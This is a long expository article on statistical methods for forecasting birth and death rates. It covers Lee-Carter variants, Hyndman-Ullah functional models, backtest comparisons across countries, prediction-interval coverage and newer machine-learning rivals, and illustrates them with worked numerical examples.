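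New Zealand adopted the product-ratio method for its official population projections in 2012. Stats NZ's *Forecasting mortality in New Zealand* describes forecasts that run for 100 years, over which separate forecasts for men and women could easily become implausible. Stats NZ used ARIMA models and ARFIMA models, a related family in which the effect of a shock can fade very slowly. It said the method's main advantage over the original Hyndman-Ullah version was its guarantee that forecast male and female death rates would not diverge.

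## Applying the method to birth rates

Lee adapted the Lee-Carter model to American births in 1993, a year after the original study, and Hyndman and Ullah designed their functional method for births as well as deaths. Both methods had to allow for the lack of a steady trend in birth rates.

### The total fertility rate

The total fertility rate is the sum of one year's birth rates at all ages. It is the average number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at that year's rates throughout. Like life expectancy at birth, it applies one year's rates to a whole life. *Forecasting Births*, from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, calls it a synthetic measure because no real group of women need ever have children at those rates.

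Suppose that in one year, 7 of every 1,000 women aged 15–19 give birth, as do 33 per 1,000 at 20–24, 80 at 25–29, 110 at 30–34, 60 at 35–39, 13 at 40–44 and 1 at 45–49. These rates add up to 304. A woman spends five years in each age group, so at these rates 1,000 women would have 5 × 304 = 1,520 children in their lifetimes, or 1.52 each, which is the total fertility rate. In rich countries, a rate of about 2.1 replaces the parents' generation.

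### Why births are harder to forecast than deaths

Lee and Carter's index of American mortality fell at a fairly even pace for ninety years, but the total fertility rate changed much less evenly. According to the Social Security Administration's *A Stochastic Model*, it fell from 3.68 in 1957 to 1.74 in 1976, then rose again and stayed near 2.0 from 1990 to 2002.

The random walk with drift suits the mortality index well but gives absurd results for birth rates. Between 1957 and 1976 the rate fell by an average of 0.10 children per woman a year. A forecast that continued this drift would have reached zero in 1993. The drift estimated from 1976 to 2002 is positive, at 0.01 a year.

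The ages at which women have children also change. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, but each generation has them a tenth of a year later in life than the generation born the year before. Births that would have taken place over ten calendar years are now spread over eleven, so the total fertility rate is 2 × 10/11, or 1.82, for as long as the postponement continues. The rate returns to 2.0 when the postponement stops. A fall in the total fertility rate can therefore be temporary or permanent, and the yearly rates alone don't show which.

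### Lee's model with one index

In *Modeling and forecasting the time series of U.S. fertility* (1993), Lee kept the single index but applied it to the birth rates themselves, not to their logarithms:

f(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + e(x,t)

Here f(x,t) is the birth rate at age x in year t, a(x) is the average rate at that age, and k(t) is now a fertility index. If the b(x) sum to 1, adding up the equation over all ages gives, apart from the errors,

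total fertility rate = A + k(t)

where A is the sum of the a(x). If A is 2.4 and the index is −0.6, the total fertility rate is 1.8. At an age with an average rate of 0.150 and a b(x) of 0.08, the birth rate falls to 0.150 − 0.048 = 0.102.

If the model used the logs of birth rates, the total fertility rate would be a sum of exponentials, so a forecaster could not read it directly from the index. The tiny birth rates of women in their late forties would also influence the fit as much as the rates of women in their late twenties.

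The drawback is that the equation can give negative birth rates at individual ages. If the average rate at age 45 is 0.002 and b(x) there is 0.004, an index of −0.6 gives a rate of −0.0004. Lee found that the model fitted poorly at older ages but thought it adequate for his purpose.

A single index also can't represent postponement. If k(t) stays the same, the fitted rate at every age stays the same too. Yet when women postpone births, the rate at 22 can fall and the rate at 32 rise while the total hardly changes.

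### Limits and a long-run level

A forecast that runs to 2065 can drift to impossible values, so Lee set a lower and an upper limit, L and U, for the total fertility rate F. He then forecast a transformed version of it, which is an inverse logistic transform:

g = ln((F − L) / (U − F))

Any value of g converts back to a rate between L and U. With illustrative limits of 0 and 4, a rate of 2.1 children per woman becomes g = 0.10. A forecast interval of 0.10 ± 1.6 runs from −1.5 to 1.7, which converts back to rates of 0.73 and 3.38. An interval calculated on the untransformed scale could have included negative rates.

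Lee forecast the transformed index with an ARMA(1,0,1) model, in which each year's value depends on the previous year's value and on this year's and last year's shocks. Writing μ for the long-run level, the model is

g(t) − μ = c(g(t−1) − μ) + shock(t) + q × shock(t−1)

With c between 0 and 1, the forecast moves back towards μ, which Lee set in advance rather than estimating it from the data. The central forecast for 2065 is therefore close to this assumed value, and the data mainly affect how far fertility may stray from it. Lee accordingly said he was mainly interested in the variance of the errors and in how errors in different years are related. Lee and Tuljapurkar set the long-run level at 2.1, the replacement level, in a population forecast they published in 1994.

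### How wide the intervals are

Official forecasters usually publish high and low variants in which fertility stays high or low throughout. Lee pointed out that these variants should be compared with an interval for average fertility over the whole forecast rather than for a single year, because years of high and low fertility partly cancel out. The average matters more for a pension system, which depends on births over several decades.

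He found that the interval for average fertility up to 2065 was about three-fifths as wide as the interval for fertility in 2065 alone, but still far wider than the official band. The interval for the average began to shrink very slightly after about 50 years.

A simplified model shows where these results come from. Suppose that fertility's distance from its long-run level is each year 0.965 times the previous year's distance, plus a shock. The standard deviations of the forecast errors, in multiples of the standard deviation of one year's shock, are:

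| Years ahead | Fertility in that year | Average fertility up to that year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.72 | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 3.48 | 2.21 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 3.76 | 2.38 | 0.63 |
| 75 | 3.80 | 2.32 | 0.61 |

The uncertainty about a single year stops growing because the tendency to return to the long-run level offsets new shocks. The average then covers more swings in both directions, so its uncertainty peaks at about 50 years and declines a little. If a typical shock were 0.1 children, the 95 per cent interval after 75 years would be about 0.75 children either side of the central forecast for the single year and about 0.45 for the average.

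Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li (2004), in *Random Scenario Forecasts Versus Stochastic Forecasts*, compared models of this type with random scenarios. In a random scenario, experts give a probability distribution for the final level of fertility, and each simulated path moves smoothly towards a level drawn from that distribution. The time series models gave fertility a much larger variance and made neighbouring years much less alike. Smooth paths leave out baby booms and busts, so a forecaster who uses them must rely on the experts to make the intervals wide enough.

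### Australian births: a transformation between raw rates and logs

Hyndman and Ullah reported the same advantage over Lee-Carter for Australian birth rates as for French deaths. Users of the method now usually transform birth rates with the Box-Cox formula, which lies between Lee's raw rates and the logs used for mortality:

m = (f^κ − 1) / κ

If κ is 1, m is the raw rate minus 1, and as κ approaches 0, m approaches the log. Shang and Booth (2020), in *Synergy in fertility forecasting*, followed Hyndman and Booth in setting κ to 0.4, because this value gave relatively small forecast errors in backtests. The table shows how much a 10 per cent increase in the birth rate changes the quantity being modelled on each scale:

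| Births per 1,000 women | Raw rate | Box-Cox, κ = 0.4 | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.095 |

On the raw scale, the ages of highest fertility dominate the fit, and on the log scale they have no more influence than the ages at which almost nobody gives birth. With κ at 0.4 they have more influence, but only about six times as much. The transformation also keeps the forecast rates from becoming negative.

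The smoothing also changes, because birth rates rise with age to a single peak and then fall, whereas death rates must rise with age above some point. Shang and Booth therefore used a concave spline, a curve that bends downwards throughout.

### One component for timing, one for level

Hyndman's slides show the two main components for Australia, with data up to 2009 and forecasts to 2029. The first is negative at some ages and positive at others, and as its index rises, births shift from younger women to older ones. The second is positive at nearly every age, so fertility as a whole rises and falls with its index.

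Suppose the average rates are 100 births per 1,000 women in their twenties and 80 in their thirties. If the timing component is −1 for women in their twenties and +1 for those in their thirties, an index of 10 changes both rates to 90, so births are postponed but the total stays the same. If the level component is 1 for both groups, an index of −20 lowers the rates to 80 and 60. Lee's model has only one age pattern, so it would have to approximate both kinds of change with that pattern.

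The timing index ranged from roughly −10 to 10 in the past, but its forecast interval for 2029 extends to about 25. The interval for the level index stays roughly within the index's past range of −4 to 8. Most of the uncertainty in this forecast is therefore about how far births will continue to shift to later ages.

Shang (2013), in *ftsa*, a guide to software for such models, fitted two components to Australian fertility data from 1921 to 2006 and forecast to 2026. In the forecast, the age of peak fertility continued to rise. But the forecasts of both indices soon levelled off and their 80 per cent intervals widened very quickly, which Shang took as a sign that the model has difficulty with medium- and long-term forecasting.

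### How accurate the component methods are

In 2012 Shang compared versions of the Hyndman-Ullah method on birth rates from 15 mostly rich countries, forecasting 1 to 20 years ahead. The version that gives recent years more weight had the most accurate central forecasts and intervals. Shang and Booth later described its advantage as marginal.

Their own test covers 17 countries and adds simpler rivals. They fitted each model to data up to 1991, forecast up to 20 years ahead, then added a year and forecast again, using the rates up to 2011 as the check. The simplest rival is a random walk without drift, which forecasts that the birth rate at each age will stay as it is. The mean absolute errors, in births per 1,000 women at a single age, were:

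| Model | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyndman-Ullah | 1.6 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| Robust Hyndman-Ullah | 1.6 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| Weighted Hyndman-Ullah | 1.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 20.8 |
| No change | 1.6 | 5.9 | 10.7 | 20.7 |
| Random walk with drift | 1.7 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 22.4 |
| ARIMA model for each age | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 21.9 |
| Plain average of all six | 1.4 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 18.8 |

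At a total fertility rate of 1.7, the average birth rate over the 35 ages is about 49 per 1,000, so an error of 20 per 1,000 is very large. The Hyndman-Ullah method was 10 per cent more accurate than the no-change forecast ten years ahead, but only 3 per cent more accurate 20 years ahead. The 20-year figures come from a single forecast per country, all made from 1991, so they are weak evidence of small differences between models.

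The random walk with drift, the standard model for the mortality index, gave the worst forecasts at every horizon. Birth rates changed direction in several countries during the test, and this model continues the earlier trend. The robust version, which drops the most unusual 5 per cent of the data, did no better than the ordinary one. Shang and Booth give the baby boom as an example of the kind of outlier it removes, but fertility stayed high for many years during the baby boom, whereas an epidemic can raise mortality for a single year.

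They scored each interval by its width plus a penalty if the actual value fell outside it, so lower scores are better. For an 80 per cent interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the actual value and the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 80 to 120 scores 40 if the actual rate is 110, and 40 + 50 = 90 if it is 125. The ordinary Hyndman-Ullah method averaged 8 one year ahead, 50 at ten years and 112 at 20. The no-change model averaged 9, 54 and 107, so its intervals were better at 20 years.

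The plain average of the six models' forecasts was more accurate than any single model at 10 and 20 years ahead. Averaging helps when models err in different directions. If one forecast is 10 too high and another 6 too low, their average is 2 too high. Weighting each model by its past accuracy gave almost the same result as weighting them equally. Both methods reduced the typical error by 4 to 23 per cent, depending on the model they were compared with.

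Shang and Booth also cite a 2018 study in which Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä tested 20 methods, in 162 variants, on how well they predicted the final family size of women still of childbearing age. Only four methods consistently beat the assumption that birth rates would not change. Among those four, the complex Bayesian models did no better than simple extrapolation.

### From birth rates to a population forecast

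Hyndman and Booth (2008) fitted separate functional models to Australian mortality, fertility and migration, using data for 1921 to 2004, and combined them to forecast the population over 20 years (*Stochastic population forecasts using functional data models for mortality, fertility and migration*).

Migration was the hardest part because detailed records were lacking. Hyndman and Booth estimated it as a remainder. Suppose 140,000 people are aged 30 at the start of a year and 100 of them die during the year. Without migration, 139,900 people aged 31 would remain at the start of the next. If the official count is 141,200, the estimate of net migration is 1,300. This figure also contains any error in the two population counts, and the migration model treats that error as real movement.

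The forecast then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a Box-Cox power for each part separately, so as to minimise forecast errors in backtests.
2. Fit the components and forecast their indices.
3. Adjust the estimated uncertainty so that the variance of forecasts one year ahead equals the variance of such errors in the past.
4. Simulate one possible future for the rates of death, birth and migration.
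5. Move every age group forward a year: subtract deaths, add migrants, and multiply the number of women at each age by their birth rate to get the newborns.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times and read the intervals off the results.

Step 5 is the cohort-component method, which nearly all statistical offices use. Because it simulates whole futures, it carries errors in fertility forward correctly. A simulated future with few births in its first years also has few schoolchildren five to ten years later.

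In the 2008 forecast, men's and women's death rates could drift apart because Hyndman and Booth did not yet know how to prevent this in a functional model. In *Coherent population forecasting using R*, a post republished on R-bloggers, Hyndman shows how to add the product-ratio method of 2013 and uses it to forecast Australia's population 50 years ahead from 2009.

### The fall in fertility after 2008

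Shang and Booth's test years end in 2011, when the decline of the following decade had hardly begun. Australia provides a simple test of how well extrapolation would have predicted that decline. Lattimore and Pobke's *Recent Trends in Australian Fertility* (2008) put the total fertility rate at 1.93 in 2007, after a long fall and then about six years of increase. They thought the rate might have stabilised at between 1.75 and 1.9. According to Capuano's *The millennial "baby blip" is now over*, it peaked at 2.02 in 2008 and had fallen to 1.74 by 2017, then the lowest on record. It was 1.48 in 2024.

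| Forecast for 2024 | Rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 2008 | 2.02 | +0.54 |
| Lattimore and Pobke's range | 1.75 to 1.90 | +0.27 to +0.42 |
| No change from 2017 | 1.74 | +0.26 |
| Trend of 2008–2017 continued | 1.52 | +0.04 |

Only the last forecast comes close, and choosing 2008 as its starting point requires hindsight. A forecaster in 2008 who extended the trend of the previous six years would have predicted a further rise. Shang's functional forecast from 2006 would not have predicted the decline either, because its indices soon level off and so cannot produce a decline lasting 16 years.

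The no-change forecast from 2008 missed the decline in Australia by 0.54 children per woman, or 15 births per 1,000 women at each of 35 ages. In Shang and Booth's test, no-change forecasts 16 years ahead had an average error of 16 per 1,000, so users should have expected an error of about this size from extrapolation's record up to 2011.

The same happened in the United States. Continuing the slight upward drift of 1976–2002 would have given a rate of about 2.2 in 2024, but the actual rate was about 1.6. A model like Lee's, with a long-run level of 2.1, would also have missed the decline because it pulls the forecast towards that level, though its wide intervals were more useful than its central forecast.

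### Rival methods and the assumption of a recovery

Alkema, Raftery and colleagues developed a rival approach for the United Nations in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (2010). They argued that models like those of Lee and of Hyndman and Booth suit countries where fertility has already fallen and now fluctuates, but not countries where it is still falling from a high level.

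Their model forecasts only the total fertility rate, in five-year steps. While a country's fertility is falling, the rate follows a random walk whose drift depends on its current level. The decline starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as fertility becomes low. The estimated decline peaked at about one child per five years in Thailand and about 0.4 in India. For a country with few observations, the model also uses data from all the others.

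The second part of the model starts once fertility has risen twice in a row from below 2. From then on, forecasts move towards the replacement level and fluctuate around it. In backtests from 1980 and 1995, the forecast intervals contained about the expected share of actual values. But those tests also end by 2010, and in the years that followed, fertility moved away from the replacement level, contrary to the model's assumption.

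Australia's official forecasters also assume a recovery, though a smaller one. For the near term, the Centre for Population (2026) predicts births from pregnancy scans four months earlier, which works because the pregnancies have already begun. After that, it expects the pressures now holding fertility down to fade and the rate to settle at 1.62 by 2031–32. A column in InDaily Queensland, *Updated population projections show us Australia's future* (2026), accepts the Centre's assumptions about deaths and migration but questions its assumption about fertility.

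If the average decline since 2008 continued instead, the rate would be about 1.24 in 2031. With the same number of women, there would be almost a quarter fewer births than under the official forecast. There is no strong evidence for either number, because the extrapolation continues a trend that may end at any time and the official forecast assumes that it will end soon.

McDonald and Kippen, two Australian demographers, argue that statistical agencies have forecast births badly for 50 years. They attribute the errors in the first ten years or so of a forecast mainly to poor method, not unforeseen social change. The usual method predicts births from a woman's age alone. They consider accurate forecasts impossible more than about ten years ahead, because the mothers of the 2040s had not yet been born.

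Following each generation of women, instead of adding up the rates of one calendar year, can show whether women are having fewer children or just having them later, but it takes years. If Australian women born in 1995, who were 29 in 2024, are just having children later, the total fertility rate will recover as they reach their late thirties, and the Centre for Population's figure may turn out to be right. Their final family size will not be known until the 2040s.

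## Ten countries, 1986 to 2000: which version forecast best

The first evidence for each version of the Lee-Carter method came from its inventors, who used different countries, years and measures of error. In 2006 Booth and colleagues ran the same backtest on five versions. This comparison was not fully independent, because Heather Booth, Rob Hyndman, Leonie Tickle and Piet de Jong had each helped to design one of the five.

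They chose ten countries with reliable data from 1921 or earlier: Australia, Canada, Denmark, England and Wales, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Men and women counted separately, which made 20 populations. Booth and colleagues fitted every version to data up to 1985, forecast the death rates at each age for 1986 to 2000, and compared them with the actual rates. The versions differed as follows:

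| Version | Start of fitting period | Adjustment of the index | Jump-off rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 1900 (1921 in Australia and Canada) | Total deaths | Fitted |
| Lee-Miller | 1950 | Life expectancy | Observed |
| Booth-Maindonald-Smith | Chosen by rule, 1962 to 1976 | Deaths at each age | Fitted |
| Hyndman-Ullah | 1950 | None | Fitted |
| De Jong-Tickle | 1950 | None | Smoothed average of the last two years |

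The testers first tried the Hyndman-Ullah method with robust fitting on all available years. They then switched to data from 1950 onward without robust fitting, because this gave slightly more accurate forecasts.

### De Jong and Tickle's smoothed model

In the Lee-Carter model, nothing connects the age response at 40 with the age response at 41, so chance irregularities between neighbouring ages carry over into the forecast. De Jong and Tickle build a(x) and b(x) from a small number of smooth curves over age:

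ln m(x,t) = Σ X(x,j)(a(j) + b(j)k(t)) + e(x,t)

Here X(x,j) is the height of curve j at age x, which the forecaster fixes in advance, and the sum runs over the curves. Suppose two curves have heights of 0.6 and 0.4 at age 42 and 0.5 each at age 43, and their coefficients b(j) are 0.010 and 0.006. The age response is then 0.0084 at 42 and 0.0080 at 43, and it can't jump between the two ages. With 96 age groups, the Lee-Carter model needs 192 values of a(x) and b(x), while a model with twelve curves would need 24. If there are as many curves as ages, and each curve is 1 at its own age and 0 elsewhere, the equation becomes the Lee-Carter equation.

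De Jong and Tickle also estimate the whole model in one step, instead of running an SVD and then fitting a time series model to its result. They treat the index as an unobserved random walk with drift and estimate it with the Kalman filter. For each year, the filter predicts the index from the previous year's value, compares the predicted death rates with the observed ones, and corrects the index by part of the difference. They choose the parameter values that make the observed rates most probable.

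### Errors in death rates

The mean absolute errors over the 15 years, averaged over the ten countries, were:

| Version | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | Life expectancy, men | Life expectancy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Lee-Miller | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Booth-Maindonald-Smith | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Hyndman-Ullah | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
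| De Jong-Tickle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

An error of 0.15 in the log death rate means that the forecast rate was about 16 per cent too high or 14 per cent too low. An error of 0.45 means that it was 57 per cent too high or 36 per cent too low. A statistical test found a clear difference between the original Lee-Carter method and the other four, but no significant difference between any two of those four.

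The original method's forecasts of death rates were mostly too low, especially for women, whose log death rates it underestimated by 0.38 on average. Booth and colleagues found that the large errors were at younger ages and that the forecasts for old people were slightly too high. They attribute these errors to the long fitting period, which made b(x) too large at young ages for the years after 1985.

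The other versions had a milder form of the same problem. All five forecast too few deaths among men in their thirties and women aged 20 to 45, and too many among men over 45.

### Why the ranking changed for life expectancy

The large gap in accuracy between the methods' forecasts of death rates disappeared when Booth and colleagues compared forecasts of life expectancy. If all five methods were equally accurate, differences at least as large as those they found would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). For French men, the original Lee-Carter method had an error of 0.35 in log death rates, nearly three times that of any other version, but its error in life expectancy, 0.63 years, was the smallest of the five.

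This can happen because life expectancy depends mostly on the ages at which many people die, and because errors in opposite directions cancel when a life table combines the ages. Suppose, using the American life table for 2024, that a forecast puts the death rate at ages 10–14 at half its true level and overstates the rate at ages 80–84 by 2 per cent. The first error adds about ten days to life expectancy and the second takes away about nine, so the forecast of life expectancy is almost exactly right.

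The original method made errors of this kind, forecasting rates that were too low for the young and too high for the old. Booth and colleagues therefore called the finer differences in the accuracy of life expectancy forecasts "largely a matter of luck". They also warned that such errors would eventually produce an unrealistic age pattern, which would distort a population forecast even if the life expectancy forecast remained accurate.

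The errors did not fully cancel for men. All five methods underestimated male life expectancy, by 0.6 to 1.0 years on average, because they forecast too many deaths above age 45. None of the five had a significant bias for women.

### Twenty-four versions of one method

The Lee-Carter, Lee-Miller and Booth-Maindonald-Smith versions differ in three choices at once, so comparing them does not show which choice matters. Booth and colleagues therefore tried every combination of three fitting periods, four adjustments (including none) and two kinds of jump-off rates. The "long" period starts in 1900 or 1921, and the "short" one starts in the year chosen by the Booth-Maindonald-Smith rule. The table gives mean absolute errors for men and women together:

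| Fitting period | Adjustment | Log rates, fitted start | Log rates, observed start | Life expectancy, fitted start | Life expectancy, observed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | None | 0.236 | 0.177 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| Long | Total deaths | **0.384** | 0.184 | **0.78** | 0.72 |
| Long | Life expectancy | 0.309 | 0.181 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Long | Deaths at each age | 0.300 | 0.181 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
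| 1950 | None | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 1950 | Total deaths | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 1950 | Life expectancy | 0.179 | **0.171** | 0.76 | **0.74** |
| 1950 | Deaths at each age | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Short | None | 0.154 | 0.166 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Short | Total deaths | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Short | Life expectancy | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Short | Deaths at each age | **0.157** | 0.169 | **0.53** | 0.50 |

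The figures in bold belong, from top to bottom, to the Lee-Carter, Lee-Miller and Booth-Maindonald-Smith versions.

Combining a short fitting period, no adjustment and fitted jump-off rates gave the largest improvement, lowering the error in log death rates by 60 per cent, from 0.384 to 0.154. A single change to the original method achieves most of that gain. The error falls to 0.171 with only a shorter fitting period, to 0.184 with only observed jump-off rates, and to 0.236 with only the adjustment dropped. The gains overlap because all three changes reduce the same misfit at young ages in 1985. With a short fitting period, dropping the adjustment lowers the error only from 0.171 to 0.154, and then switching to observed rates raises it slightly.

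For life expectancy, the fitting period made by far the most difference. All eight combinations with a short period had errors of about half a year, and all the others had errors of at least 0.72 years. The adjustment hardly mattered, except when a long fitting period was combined with fitted jump-off rates. Without the adjustment, that combination had an error of 1.81 years, the worst in the table. The unadjusted index falls too slowly over a long period, so the forecast life expectancy starts too low and rises too slowly. Matching total deaths corrects this, which is why it can improve forecasts of life expectancy even when it makes forecasts of death rates worse.

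The more elaborate methods, Hyndman-Ullah and De Jong-Tickle, had errors of 0.149 and 0.150 in log death rates. These were 14 to 20 per cent smaller than the errors of the single-index versions that also used data from 1950 and started their forecasts from fitted rates, but only about 3 per cent smaller than the error of the best version with a short fitting period. In life expectancy their errors were 0.66 and 0.71 years, larger than those of any version with a short fitting period.

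The best of 24 combinations is bound to look better in the test that selected it than in a new one. The short periods also suited these years because they left out most of the stagnation of the 1960s, and the faster decline that followed continued through the 1990s.

### Forecasting one year ahead, thirty times

A test with 1985 as the only jump-off year can't show how much the ranking depends on that choice. Shang and colleagues varied it in their one-year-ahead forecasts for 1975 to 2004, which provided the French figures given earlier. These are the average errors over the 14 countries:

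| Version | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | Life expectancy, men | Life expectancy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 0.326 | 0.426 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Lee-Carter without adjustment | 0.185 | 0.192 | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| Lee-Miller | 0.128 | 0.156 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Booth-Maindonald-Smith | 0.132 | 0.170 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Hyndman-Ullah, from 1950 | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
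| Weighted Hyndman-Ullah | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The original method again gave the worst forecasts of death rates. Leaving out the adjustment again improved those forecasts but made the forecasts of life expectancy worse. This time Lee-Miller was the best of these versions for life expectancy, although it had been the worst for men in 2006. One year ahead, most of the error is jump-off error, which Lee-Miller avoids by starting from the observed rates. Over 15 years, the error in the trend matters more.

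The Booth-Maindonald-Smith version lost its advantage for a different reason. Its rule for setting the first year of the fitting period had given years from 1962 to 1976 when the data ended in 1985. When the data ended in 1974, it gave years between 1936 and 1954 in every country but Iceland, where it gave 1838. The fitting period was no longer short because the break around 1970 was too recent for the rule to detect. The method's accuracy therefore depends on whether the last change of trend happened long enough before the jump-off year for the rule to detect it.

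Shang and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which ignores death rates and extends life expectancy at its average yearly gain since 1950. Its average error one year ahead was 0.22 years for men and 0.21 for women, lower than that of any method in the table. When they weighted countries by population, which gives Iceland's erratic figures almost no influence, the weighted Hyndman-Ullah method was slightly better for women.

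Ten years ahead, the simple rival still did better for men, underestimating their life expectancy by 0.4 years, while Lee-Miller underestimated it by 1.1. Shang and colleagues attribute Lee-Miller's larger error to the fixed b(x), which makes life expectancy rise more and more slowly even when the index falls in a straight line. For women, the simple rival was 0.8 years too high and the weighted Hyndman-Ullah method 0.4 years too low. The simple rival can't replace a mortality model, because pension funds and statistical offices need death rates by age, but its results show that modelling the ages separately adds little to the accuracy of life expectancy forecasts.

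### Intervals that fit life expectancy but not old age

The 2006 comparison covered only central forecasts. Shang and colleagues also tested prediction intervals, and found that every method's intervals for death rates were too narrow. On average, the original Lee-Carter method's 80 per cent intervals contained only 24 per cent of the actual log death rates for men and 16 per cent for women. The weighted Hyndman-Ullah method came closest, with coverage about 18 percentage points off the 80 per cent target.

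The 2008 Social Security working paper, *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates*, tested forecasts up to 25 years ahead in 16 countries. Its version of Lee-Carter matches total deaths, starts from observed rates and uses all available years. The rival model treats each age separately, except that shocks at different ages are related. In that model, each year's rate of improvement depends partly on the previous year's and partly on a long-run average. Neither model gave clearly better central forecasts, and over all ages and horizons each had the smaller error in eight countries.

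The intervals differed much more. The table gives the share of actual values that fell inside Lee-Carter's 90 per cent intervals:

| Country | Ages 0–19 | Ages 20–64 | Ages 65 and over | Life expectancy, 16 or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Japan | 37% | 35% | 38% | 100% |
| Norway | 93% | 86% | 24% | 100% |
| United Kingdom | 100% | 85% | 32% | 80% |
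| United States | 73% | 59% | 76% | 100% |

Japan is the clearest case. At every stage of life, most of its death rates fell outside their forecast intervals, yet its life expectancy never did. In the Lee-Carter model a shock moves death rates at all ages together, so errors at different ages can't cancel and the interval for life expectancy is wide. The actual errors partly cancelled, so life expectancy stayed within that interval.

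For people over 65, the intervals were too narrow in most countries because their width is proportional to b(x), which is small at old ages when the data go back a century or more. France is probably an exception because its series starts in 1899 and includes both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The study treated those years as ordinary data, which made the estimated shocks large.

These narrow intervals matter for pensions. The study calculated the ratio of people aged 65 and over to people aged 20 to 64 from each set of death rates, leaving out births and migration. In five of the 16 countries, Lee-Carter's intervals for forecasts 16 or more years ahead never contained the actual ratio. The rival model's intervals were usually too wide, and the study recommends it to pension planners as the more cautious choice.

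### When the trend changes

Duerst, Schöley and Bohk-Ewald (2023), in *A Validation Workflow for Mortality Forecasting*, tested only the Lee-Carter method, but over a far longer period. They fitted it to 30 years of data, forecast the next 20, then moved both periods forward by a year and repeated the process. They did this for 24 countries, going as far back as the data allowed. The earliest Swedish forecasts start in 1780 and the latest ones in 1997.

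To find out when the method fails, they calculated each forecast's trend change, which is the average yearly gain in life expectancy over the 20 forecast years minus the average yearly gain over the 30 fitted years. If life expectancy rose by 0.3 years a year in the fitting period and by 0.1 afterwards, the trend change is −0.2, and a forecast that continued the old pace would end up 4 years too high. The forecast errors followed the trend change closely, and forecasts were too low where gains sped up and too high where they slowed down.

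Forecasts for women that started between 1980 and 1997 were mostly accurate, but those that started between the late nineteenth century and about 1960 were often poor. Over all starting years, the errors in life expectancy were larger for men than for women in every region.

Most of the regional averages are hard to compare, since northern Europe's include forecasts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Japan and the four eastern European countries all have data starting between 1947 and 1950, so their forecasts start in much the same years. The root mean squared error in life expectancy was 1.1 years for Japanese men and 5.6 years for eastern European men. Male life expectancy in eastern Europe had stagnated under communism and rose quickly after 1990, so the forecasts were too low by 6.5 per cent on average. The method and the length of the fitting period were the same in both regions,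 and the difference in error between them is many times larger than any difference between versions in the 2006 comparison.

Duerst and colleagues also found that Lee-Carter forecast lifespan disparity less accurately than life expectancy. Lifespan disparity is the average number of years of life that people lose when they die, and it measures how unequal the ages at death are. They then checked the method against United Nations data, where the errors were largest for Africa, and recommended it only for rich countries with low mortality. They tested no other methods, so we can't tell from their study whether another version would have forecast better through the changes of trend.

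### Neural networks and other recent rivals

A neural network is a flexible function with many numbers that a computer adjusts until the function reproduces the data. *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates* (2025) points out that neural networks usually need large data sets, but a country adds only one set of death rates a year.

Researchers have tried to address this in several ways. *Functional regression with randomized signatures* (2025) lists a neural network by Richman and Wüthrich that extends the Lee-Carter model to several populations at once, so that one country's forecast can draw on the others' data. It also lists work by Marino, Levantesi and Nigri, who use a neural network to improve the method's forecast distributions, and by Schnürch and Korn, who produce both central forecasts and intervals.

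Another approach, called "zero-shot" forecasting, applies a model already trained on many kinds of time series to death rates without further training. *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates* tests such models and also reports earlier successes for machine learning. In one study, random forests, which average the predictions of many simple decision trees, improved existing mortality models more than other machine learning methods did. In another, a modified version of the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, forecast death rates in major countries more accurately than Lee-Carter.

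Other new methods change the matrix algebra. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) builds on the Tucker decomposition, an extension of the SVD to tables with more than two dimensions.

Outperforming the original Lee-Carter method can be weak evidence that a new method is good, because the original had more than twice the error of its simplest variants in the 2006 comparison. To show that its added complexity is useful, a new method has to beat a version of Lee-Carter with a recent fitting period and observed jump-off rates.

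### From 15 years to 50

The 2006 comparison covers 15 years, but official forecasts often run for 50 or more. Booth and colleagues thought their results would probably hold for other rich countries but were less sure about other periods and longer horizons. All the forecasts start in 1985, and the ten countries had gone through similar changes, so testing 20 populations was closer to running one large test than 20 separate ones.

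Errors in the trend grow with the horizon, while the jump-off errors that account for much of the difference between versions fade. Suppose that the whole error in life expectancy in the 2006 test came from the trend and grew evenly. The average forecast was 8 years ahead, so Lee-Miller's error of 0.74 years would mean 0.09 years for each year ahead, and the best short-period version's error of 0.48 years would mean 0.06. After 50 years the errors would be 4.6 and 3.0 years. The difference between the two versions would grow from 0.26 years in the test to 1.6 years, but only if the short-period version's trend remained the better one throughout.

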